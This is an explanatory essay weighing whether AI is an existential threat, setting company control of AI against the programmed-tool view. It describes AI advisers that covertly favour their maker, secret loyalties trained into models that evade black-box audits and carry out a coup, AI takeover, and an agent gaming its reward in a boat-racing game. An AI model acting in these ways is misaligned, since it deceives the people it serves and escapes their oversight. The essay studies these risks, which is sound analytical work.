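# Whether AI systems are an existential threat: company control, the programmed-tool objection and the case for catastrophic risk

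## What an existential threat is and how AI systems are made

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that work out from their inputs how to produce predictions, text, recommendations, decisions or actions. People disagree about whether such systems threaten humanity's future. Some argue that AI is an existential threat because a few powerful companies control the algorithms and will direct them without effective checks (the company-control argument). Others take the tool view, that AI systems cannot be an existential threat because they are programmed tools that only carry out human purposes and have no goals or intelligence of their own. The mainstream case for catastrophic risk rests instead mainly on loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests.

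A person can worry both that a few companies will control AI and that humans will lose control of it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, includes both concerns. Its summary says that concentration in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. People also disagree partly because they use the words "existential" and "algorithm" loosely.

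### What counts as existential

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classified dangers by how many people they affect and how severely. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills them or permanently and severely reduces their chance of living the life they aspire to. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would end Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom specified that the extinction must be premature and the lost potential must be for "desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives a shorter definition in *The precipice*, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the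 two definitions as essentially equivalent, since a species that dies out also loses its potential.

To explain why permanence matters so much, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only total extinction would prevent all future human history. Bostrom roughly estimates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. However, Greaves notes that on some views in population ethics it is unclear how bad it is that future people never come to exist. People who doubt that extinction is especially bad would probably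 still count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe of the relevant size, so the broader concept remains useful to them.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three endpoints. Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Irreversible civilisational collapse leaves people alive but permanently destroys the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps in prosperity, but lose any real say over the course of civilisation and any realistic way of getting it back. A global catastrophe is less severe than all three and means worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover.

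Evidence for one of these outcomes does not carry over to the next. Human populations live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Someone who argues that AI could wreck the world economy therefore has still to explain what would kill the survivors, or what would stop them from rebuilding. Sienicki and Sienicki set the point out in probabilities. Let C be a worldwide catastrophe that AI brings about, E the arrival of any of the endpoints, and Q the probability that humanity avoids all of them once C has happened. Then

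P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

They offer no estimates, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If C had a 10 per cent chance of happening and humanity then had a 95 per cent chance of avoiding every endpoint, the first term would be 0.5 per cent. The second term covers endpoints that arrive without any disaster, such as a slow handover of decisions that nobody can later reverse. Evidence that humanity would recover from almost any disaster would therefore reduce the first term but not the second.

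In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rightly complain that both sides switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying whether they mean different things. They propose narrowing "existential risk" to mean primarily the risk of human extinction, because the debate about AI is mostly about extinction. This definition is tidy, but it would settle much of the present dispute without considering the evidence. In most company-control scenarios the public survives under rulers it cannot remove, so the definition would exclude those scenarios from the start.

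Cotton-Barratt and Ord made an older argument against the narrow reading in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. On an extinction-only definition, the existential catastrophe is the volcano, although most of the damage was done when the regime became inescapable. They still recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever the speaker means extinction. This provides most of the clarity that Swoboda and colleagues want and allows "existential" to refer to the wider group of risks.

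The philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) uses "existential" in a different sense. In *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, he calls AI existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". He argues that people who let algorithms make daily judgements about whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch will gradually get worse at making them. Recommendation engines also reduce chance discoveries, and chatbots displace the writing assignments through which students learn to think. In his view, humanity would survive these changes, but human life would be diminished. Eisikovits also held that AI was far from able to plan out goals and subgoals. Later systems have made that claim outdated, but his worry about judgement does not depend on it.

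Someone who calls AI an existential threat in this sense may not disagree with someone who denies that it is one in Bostrom's sense. The two senses are related, though. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that smaller social harms could accumulate and weaken institutions until a further shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. On that account, lost judgement might contribute to an existential catastrophe without being one itself.

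### Three test cases

A worldwide financial crash set off by automated trading would not by itself be existential under any of the definitions above. Bostrom lists even major global recessions among the endurable risks. The crash would become existential only if it led to a collapse from which societies could never rebuild, and showing that it would do so requires a separate argument.

A world dictatorship that falls after 80 years is harder to classify. Bostrom also counted a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as an endurable risk, an extremely horrible event from which humanity could eventually recover, though he added that it might be terminal for the peoples it persecuted. Eighty years is a lifetime, but in hindsight such a dictatorship would also be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one.

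But nobody living under the regime has that hindsight. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. If the expected value of the future was 100 before the takeover, and a future under the regime is worth roughly nothing, then a takeover that leaves a 1 per cent chance of escape reduces expected value to about 1. That takeover was an existential catastrophe on the day it happened, even if the regime falls in its eightieth year. If the chance of escape was 90 per cent, expected value drops only to about 90. Greaves also leans towards expected value, partly because the obvious alternative fails. If "potential" means the best future that remains possible, a regime with a 1 per cent chance of escape has destroyed none of it.

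The definitions differ most on a comfortable population that can never again change its rulers. This is not extinction, but it does look like permanent disempowerment, since Sienicki and Sienicki allow for material prosperity. It may not fit Ord's description of an unrecoverable dystopia as a world locked into "a terrible form, with little or no value", because a well-fed, well-entertained population may not find its world terrible. Bostrom concedes that the concept is partly a value judgement here, because someone has to decide whether such a future realises only a small part of what was possible.

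It also matters who the rulers are. If AI systems rule, humanity as a whole has lost its influence, but if a company's owners rule, some human beings still steer civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how widely people must share influence for humanity to count as having it. The company-control argument must therefore assume that permanent rule by a few people is a loss of humanity's future as well as a monstrous injustice. The loss-of-control case doesn't need that premise. Many would accept it, and Ord, interviewed by Andy Fitch, gave "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime as a standard example of lost potential. But his example involves extreme oppression, and the premise is harder to accept if the population lives comfortably. Whether any such rule could last forever is a separate question of fact.

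### From written procedures to trained models

An algorithm, strictly, is a written list of steps that turns an input into an output. A programmer who wants posts to appear in date order writes a few lines of code that compare their dates. If a post turns up in the wrong place, the programmer can find the faulty line and change it. "Programmed tool" describes this kind of software well.

AI products contain plenty of such code, but the behaviour that makes them interesting comes from models, and developers build today's leading models by deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a model built this way learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. The model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights.

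To train a language model, developers run a program that feeds it a stretch of text and has it predict what comes next. The program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's weights very slightly to make the right answer a little more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People write the procedure that adjusts the weights but don't write the weights themselves, and researchers still have a poor understanding of how the finished network arrives at its outputs.

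This first stage produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The feedback may come from people who compare answers, or from an automatic check on whether a sum is right or code works. Either way, training adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned the reward, which may not be exactly what the developers intended. This does not settle whether the tool view is right, since a trained system may still be a tool.

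The same methods go into products that behave very differently. A ranking system scores posts, videos or search results, often by the predicted chance that a given user will click or keep watching, and shows the highest-scoring ones first. A chatbot produces an answer and waits for the next message. An agent pursues a task over many steps, with little or no human approval along the way. At each step it picks an action, carries it out with a web browser or some other tool, and reads the result before picking the next one. One model can serve as both chatbot and agent, and much of the difference is in the software around it. People who complain that companies steer the public through "the algorithm" usually mean ranking systems, while those who fear loss of control are mostly thinking of agents, so the two groups can easily misunderstand each other.

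A company can intervene at several points, with more control at some than at others. It chooses the training data and decides what earns a reward. It can write standing instructions, which the model receives before every conversation and users commonly never see. It decides who gets access and which tools an agent may use. It can filter what users are shown or change the formula that ranks it. Closing an account or raising one news source's score in a ranking formula takes effect as specified. Training and standing instructions work only as far as the model's behaviour follows them, which the company has to find out by testing. The claim that "the company controls the algorithm" is therefore close to literally true of a ranking formula, but much less accurate for an agent that has been working alone for hours.

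A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download gives up much of this control, because it cannot recall them. When a company keeps the weights private, outsiders have little information about the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, public knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and test the most advanced models is limited, especially for systems that companies use only internally.

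In July 2026, the United Nations panel estimated that more than a billion people a week were using conversational AI. The panel also cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months. By December, agents often finished jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems as early as 2025. Their abilities remained uneven, however, and in July the panel listed factual accuracy, long multi-step projects, work with physical systems and performance across the world's languages among their weak points.

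## The case that companies controlling AI are the danger

### Wiener and Zuboff

The fear that a few people will use computers to rule the rest is nearly as old as the computer. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed a governing machine that a Dominican friar named Dubarle imagined in *Le Monde* in December 1948. It would collect data on markets and average human psychology, then calculate how events would probably develop. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every contest and could leave everyone else to choose between ruin and co-operation.

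Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared instead that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to increase their control over everyone else. He thought people had been safe so far because machines could not yet take account of the enormous range of things human beings might do. His concern extended beyond governments to corporations, which he described, like armies and bureaus, as machines of flesh and blood. Elsewhere in the book, he complained that industrialists want every new industrial power left to investors and kept out of the government's hands. People who fear loss of control can also cite Wiener, since he warned that a machine which learns "will in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have decided.

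Some seventy years later Shoshana Zuboff (2019), a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, described companies that do much of what Dubarle had expected of the state. Her example in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* is Google, which kept records of people's searches and at first used them only to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash its investors wanted revenue, so the company began using the leftover data, which Zuboff calls "behavioural surplus", to match advertisements to users. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Companies turn the surplus into predictions of what people will do next and sell these to other businesses, so that users become the raw material. Because predictions improve with more data, companies then had reason to collect it from homes and cars as well as from web searches. They also had reason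 to influence behaviour, because steering people is the surest way to make predictions about them come true.

Zuboff blames the business model and calls the technology its puppet. Someone who believes AI is only a tool could accept this and still fear the people who control it. She also thinks democracies could restrict or even outlaw surveillance capitalism, as they did with the worst practices of early industry. If voters can still outlaw it, it is not yet an existential threat.

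### Present power and future workforces

The company-control argument has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form concerns the systems companies already use to rank what people see, screen job applicants, score borrowers and set prices. Many of its supporters work outside AI safety research and are not particularly interested in superhuman machines. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told Project Syndicate in 2024 that companies hold enormous power because they make or control technologies that affect people's rights or the role of the state. Her book *The Tech Coup* argues that companies are increasingly doing work that governments normally do.

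Zuboff also used the word "coup" in the title of a newspaper article, which she discussed with The Markup. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), she called Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg "information oligarchs" and objected that lawmakers and citizens had to keep asking what one man would do. Meg Foley Yoder reported on a Harvard panel where Zuboff, the scholar Alondra Nelson and the data scientist Cathy O'Neil discussed what happens to democracy when technological power concentrates in private hands. The Current Affairs article *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why societies let "ruthless private companies" shape the human future at all. Ehsan Shahghasemi, a communication scholar at the University of Tehran, extends Zuboff's account to chatbots, arguing that their wide use gives the companies behind them an unusual ability to shape what people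 know and how they reason.

The weak form of the case needs little speculation. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count biased hiring and lending among the harms that AI already causes, but class them as individual or local risks. The existential outcome on their list closest to company rule is a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, and biased lending is far from that.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, 2026) sets three conditions for such a concentration. AI must enable a small group to acquire power, the group must then use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Today's technology companies have gained power through AI, and how much they have disempowered anyone is debatable. But they don't meet the third condition,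 because governments can still fine them, break them up or ban their products.

The strong form concerns future AI workforces, meaning large numbers of AI agents that do the work of a company's employees, a government's officials or an army's soldiers. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) contains an early version, which says that AI giving a small group power over everyone else is a likelier threat than AI fighting humanity, as it does in films. Only the strong form could support the conclusion that AI is an existential threat. The weak form is still relevant to it, because companies that already filter people's news and advice would find it easier to keep the public from noticing or resisting a larger takeover.

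### The argument in five premises

The strong form has five premises:

1. AI systems increasingly make or filter the decisions that shape people's lives.
2. A few companies own the strongest systems and set what they do.
3. AI lets owners act without the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation has checked power until now.
4. Law, rivals and the public would not stop the owners in time.
5. The resulting control would last.

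If all five premises are true, most people permanently lose any say over the future while a small group keeps it. If only the last is false, the result could still be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one. The argument needs every premise to be true, so its conclusion is less likely than any one of them. As an illustration, someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, would give the whole argument about 17 per cent. That is well below even odds, but most people would still worry about a 17 per cent chance of permanently losing self-government.

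The argument needs AI to shape lives in a particular sense: people must act on what the systems produce in important matters, with little ability to check it. The number of people who use chatbots each week, about a billion, does not establish this, since many of them probably want a recipe or help with an email. Social media feeds come closer, because users rarely see the posts that a formula ranked low. The strong form of the argument would also require governments and armies to rely on AI in this way.

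Ownership is easier to document. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the market for AI chips, by value, in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But these large shares belong to interdependent companies at different stages of production, and the model developers OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. Owning a system also does little for a would-be ruler unless the system does what its owner wants, which is harder to ensure for an agent than for a ranking formula.

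The claim about cooperation makes the argument new. Large undertakings have always needed many people, and people can refuse. Rose Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to persuade the workforce that it is at least acceptable, but an owner of AI workers would not have to.

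Drawing on research about dictatorships, *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) explains that rulers both need and fear the institutions that use force on their behalf. Similarly, AI could make a state more capable, but it would also make the ruler dependent on whoever supplies the AI. This might give a company a hold over a government even if the company has no army.

For the claim about cooperation to be true, AI would have to do only the jobs where people could stop an owner by refusing to work, such as policing, fighting, and keeping power stations and data centres running. Many of these jobs are physical, and working with physical systems was still one of AI's weak points in mid-2026. A company that needs human technicians to replace its failed chips, for example, still depends on people who could walk out.

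The premise about law, rivals and the public depends mostly on speed. A government can sue a company, tax it or take it over, and competitors can catch up with it, so the owners have to become too strong to stop before any of this happens. Even a strong state could fail to prevent that if it is slow or badly informed. Hadshar concedes that ordinary regulation might be enough, because the people who hold power today will try very hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on.

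Finally, a regime that wanted lasting control would have to overcome the things that have ended past regimes, such as the dictator's death, desertion by supporters, rebellion and foreign intervention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one possible solution to desertion, in which a regime stores a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Whether such a method could work indefinitely is a separate dispute.

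### Apex AI and the three routes to power

Hadshar uses an invented American company, Apex AI, to illustrate how such a takeover might happen. In 2029 Apex builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists can. This sets off an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress as AI improves AI. Competitors, some in China, are only months behind. Fearing that China will overtake it, the US government merges all American AI development into one classified project under a council of nine. Apex secures three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

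By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. Apex wants to merge with a competitor, Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. When the president proposes to block the merger, the council's economic models forecast a collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The council's AI systems all run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex, but less advanced models cannot detect the bias. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger get persuasive arguments that it serves the national interest. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could openly seize the council, but they don't need to, because their systems already draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and determine what the other members see.

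In this scenario, the state sets up the council, gives Apex its seats and then comes to depend on AI companies' taxes and Apex's advice, all without anyone defeating the government. The scenario also relies heavily on the assumption that nearly every influential adviser runs on systems from the same two companies. A single independent model of similar strength, with access to the council's forecasts, might expose the bias.

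Hadshar sees three routes to extreme concentration of power: economic forces, interference with what people can know, and power grabs. Economic forces could concentrate power because about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work, much of the money would go to the owners of AI instead. Governments would also lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens. Healthy and contented people work harder, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, but this matters much less to a government that gets most of its money from AI companies. Elections might continue while politicians mainly served those companies.

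In an extreme version of the economic route, one company or country grows richer than the rest of the world combined. Hadshar lists some demanding conditions for this: the leader would need to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. No company now earns even 1 per cent of world output. Even more speculatively, she mentions that the leader in AI might be the first to claim resources in space and might then be able to defend them.

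Interference with knowledge can happen without a plot. Companies and governments have ordinary reasons to keep their work secret, and rapid progress would confuse anyone without the best AI to make sense of it. An AI adviser might favour the company that built it because someone trained it to, or because nobody thought about how its training would skew it. Deliberate campaigns could go further. Hadshar imagines AI trying to win over each member of Congress individually with tailored arguments, offers of money and expert help with re-election. She considers interference with knowledge the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would be enough by itself. It matters mainly because it would stop people from organising against the other two.

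Power grabs are the most dramatic route. In an automated military coup, someone takes over a country by gaining control of enough military AI. The army might have trained its systems to obey an official personally instead of the law, or a company far ahead in hacking might seize or disable them. The systems might also have been secretly loyal to someone else from the start. A group with vastly better AI might instead out-plan and out-persuade everyone else, or secretly build its own military force. Hadshar admits that this last possibility sounds like science fiction and would probably need a large intelligence explosion.

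A small force can carry out a coup. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A coup can succeed when the rest of the army stays out of the way for fear of bloodshed, or believes that the coup has already succeeded, an impression AI might be very good at creating. These examples are limited evidence, because coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where most of the leading AI companies are. Taking over one government would also not mean ruling the world, although it would be a large step if that government led in AI.

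Hadshar worries most about combinations of these routes, because they reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, political control makes it easier to become wealthy and to manage information, and a confused public is less likely to object to either. The experts she consulted disagreed about which route matters most.

### Loyal workforces and secret loyalties

In their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe in more detail how AI could be used to seize power. If AI surpassed the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack, they argue, it would introduce three risk factors for a coup.

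One danger is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and a working population, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. A head of state could replace many of them with AI systems that put the leader's orders above the law. Armies would presumably be cautious about this, but a race with another country might make them less cautious. Even without robot soldiers, loyal AI could help a leader by watching opponents, censoring them and doing the work of strikers.

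Secret loyalty, a more insidious danger, is a hidden disposition trained into an AI system to serve a particular person or group while appearing to work for its official users. In the report's main example, the head of an AI company has already replaced most of the staff with loyal AI and tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal too. That generation helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on, with no human employees involved who might report it. The army later buys systems descended from the compromised ones, and they carry out a coup.

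Parts of this are already possible on a small scale. Hadshar's profile describes the first demonstrations of hidden objectives as basic and easy to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that in later experiments, auditors who could only test finished models from outside mostly missed the secret loyalties planted in them, while checks on the training data reliably found the samples responsible. These models were built for testing, so they do not show that any company has done this, but the results suggest that a government could not rely on questioning a model before buying it.

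The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. Only a few organisations build the most advanced AI, and within them a few executives could reserve the strongest systems for themselves, perhaps citing security. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who shares such access with a small number of trusted researchers and begins to use the system for personal ends. Companies might also use internal AI to gain abilities normally associated with states, including sophisticated intelligence analysis and cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that apply to states. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalty more dangerous, because an executive with the best AI could use it to hide loyalties that everyone else's weaker AI would fail to find.

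However, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* names heads of state and military officials, as well as the leaders of AI projects, as the people most likely to attempt a coup. Moving control of AI from companies to a government would therefore not remove the danger. Hadshar points out that more government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

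Davidson and his co-authors also draw a close parallel between a coup of this kind and a takeover by AI itself. In both cases, people develop superhuman AI and it seizes power. A misaligned AI would take power for itself, while in a coup the AI would take it for the small group that controls it. The methods could be nearly identical, from hacking military systems to designing new weapons. Someone who thinks no AI could overpower a state should therefore doubt both scenarios, and evidence that AI could do so makes both more plausible. Davidson considers the two risks comparable in importance.

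A human coup and an AI takeover differ in whom the AI serves. The plotters of a human coup would need reliable control over very powerful systems, which people who fear loss of control think may be missing. If the plotters wrongly believed they had that control, they would have helped the AI into power and would probably lose it themselves. Hadshar suggests that doubts about alignment might discourage some would-be usurpers. Solving the technical problem of making AI obey would remove that deterrent, so it could make a human power grab easier. Several safeguards would help against both dangers, including audits for hidden objectives and security that stops insiders from tampering with training.

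### How a lead of months could become a vast lead

This is less worrying if several companies have equally good AI, because their systems could check one another and no executive would have exclusive access to a decisive capability. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another over the previous couple of years. But she argues that a gap of a few months could matter much more once AI does the research that improves AI.

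Suppose one company is three months ahead and the capability of the best AI doubles every year. The leader's systems are then about 1.2 times as capable as the runner-up's. If automated research cut the doubling time to two weeks, the same three months would make them about 90 times as capable. Capability is not really a single quantity that doubles, but the example shows why Cotra distinguishes a lead in time from a lead in ability. Faster progress can enormously widen the lead in ability while the lead in time stays the same.

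People increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Cotra compares this to the police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers with AI can exploit them, and armies may eventually need it against other armies' AI. If one company's systems were far better than everyone else's, the only adequate protection against them might be those same systems.

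The company could then gain power by selling its AI to the police and the armed forces while training it to be loyal to the company's values or the chief executive's orders. The government would then, in effect, be run by double agents. Or the company could keep the strongest AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military. Cotra considers this second possibility plausible if progress is fast enough.

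By the same arithmetic, the runner-up still reaches the leader's present level in three months, which weakens the argument. A company that wanted to rule would have to use its advantage before a rival or the state could respond, or keep accelerating so that older systems never became an adequate defence. If progress slowed, the others would catch up. Hadshar accepts that automated research might produce only a small intelligence explosion, or none, in which case no developer could keep a large lead.

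Cotra is not enthusiastic about the obvious remedy of keeping several companies at the same level, because it would be difficult to arrange precisely and a tighter race would leave companies less time to make their AI safe. She is more interested in two rules. The first would require companies to sell to anyone whatever models they use internally, which would end exclusive access. The second would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to prevent anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them to do otherwise.

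If a model is good at designing weapons, the first rule's requirement to sell it to anyone gives that ability to a great many people. Hadshar's more cautious version would give wide access where that is safe and, where it isn't, give access to several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. The second rule avoids this problem but depends on someone being able to tell what a model will do when it matters. Cotra says an independent third party would have to verify compliance with both rules. For the second, that party would probably need to inspect the training data as well as the finished model.

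## The case that AI is a programmed tool and no existential threat

In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Supporters of the tool view reason in much the same way. They may grant that a company could do terrible things with AI, but they think the machine adds no danger of its own because all its purposes come from people.

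### Turing's reply to Lovelace

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's remark in a paper on whether machines can think. He agreed that nothing she knew about the Engine gave her reason to believe it could think for itself or learn, but that didn't show that no machine ever could. The Engine was a general-purpose design, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learned.

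Turing also answered two broader versions of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not simply grow from what their teachers taught them. The second was that a machine can never surprise us. Turing said that machines surprised him very often, largely because he worked out what to expect from them in a hurry. He thought the claim wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. For example, a programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing what the rules will lead to.

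He then suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind, which would be simpler than one that imitates an adult's, and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments that make the preceding behaviour more or less likely to recur. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Today's developers are in much the same position with the models they train.

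This answers Lovelace's point about originality, but much of the tool view remains unanswered. A machine that surprises its makers may still be a tool, because it does not necessarily have purposes of its own.

### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle instead based his argument on programs' lack of understanding. In the late 1970s, a group at Yale under Roger Schank wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate it will say no, even though the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's programs could give similar answers, and some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

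Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but he can use the rules to choose which symbols to hand back in response to those he receives, going only by their shapes. People outside pass in questions and receive answers as good as a native speaker's, but Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what Searle does in the room, so running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

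Some critics replied that the whole system understands Chinese, including the rulebook and the scratch paper, even if the person inside doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, do all the calculations mentally and work outdoors. That person would then be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. Searle also thought that people speak only metaphorically when they talk about machines as if they had minds. We say that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature, for example, because "our tools are extensions of our purposes".

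Searle argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and he allowed that another machine with the same causal powers could think too. He also had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

In 2014 Searle applied this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, when he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. He wrote that such computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes and disputes this passage. Searle accepted that only behaviour matters if we want a computer to fly an aeroplane or win at chess. However, he thought that people who fear a malicious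 superintelligence must assume its malice is real, and that nothing without consciousness can really be malicious.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding and does not directly support his later conclusions about consciousness. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument but objects that a chess program without real desires still plays to win. Searle is probably right that an unconscious machine cannot be malicious, but that does not show that a machine must be malicious to be dangerous.

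### The two inferences

Lovelace's remark and Searle's argument suggest two inferences, which people who take the tool view often run together:

1. AI is programmed, so it does only what people want.
2. AI is not truly intelligent, so it is not dangerous.

Each inference needs an extra premise. Lovelace wrote about what people know how to order a machine to do, which may differ from what they want it to do. Concluding that a machine will do what people want requires that they can express their wishes accurately enough in code or training, or can correct their mistakes in time. The other inference requires that an AI system could not do harm on an existential scale without real understanding or real motives.

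Someone can accept either inference and reject the other. An engineer might think AI is truly intelligent but reliably does what its developers want. A philosopher might agree with Searle about understanding and still worry that a system without it will do something its developers never wanted.

Even if AI does only what people want, some people may want to use it to do harm. Searle found it "easy to imagine" a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone in sight, and denied only that computers would set out to do so on their own. The first inference can therefore rule out a machine that turns against everyone, including its owners, but not a massacre or a dictatorship that somebody intended.

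### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, has made one of the most developed recent arguments for the tool view. His *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy in December, attacks the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all intellectual work. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) summarised an earlier version of his argument, which already attributed fears of extinction to three connected fallacies.

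The first fallacy Mueller alleges is unlimited generality, the idea that a machine could have an intelligence that it could apply to anything. He observes that researchers disagree about whether AGI would match human intelligence or surpass it, and that both definitions depend on what human intelligence is. According to Georgia Tech's account of the paper, computers already outdo people at rapid calculation, but this does not make them creative or able to solve complex problems. AI's gold-medal results in olympiad mathematics undercut the claim about complex problems. The objection about definitions is stronger, although a machine could be dangerous without being good at everything.

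Mueller also thinks AI is many different things, each already covered by its own laws and institutions. Copyright law, for example, applies when a developer copies material from the web to train a model. Drug regulators, pharmaceutical companies and doctors can oversee AI in medicine. He would rather governments wrote rules for each use than one set for AI in general, and he believes talk of AGI distracts them from doing so.

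The second alleged fallacy is anthropomorphism, or treating machines as if they had human motives such as a desire to survive. Mueller holds that a machine's goals come only from people, who either give it instructions or train it towards a target. A chatbot, for instance, starts work when someone types a prompt. He also argues that only living things have purposes. One argument for this is that an organism has to keep itself alive, so things can go well or badly for it, whereas a computer has nothing at stake when someone switches it off. If that is right, a machine has no reason of its own to resist being switched off or to want power.

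Mueller accepts that machines sometimes do things nobody intended. His example is a boat-racing video game in which an AI system found that it could score more points by circling the course than by trying to win. Researchers who fear loss of control treat this sort of behaviour as an early form of misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Mueller blames the scoring, because the people who set up the game rewarded points when they wanted a victory.

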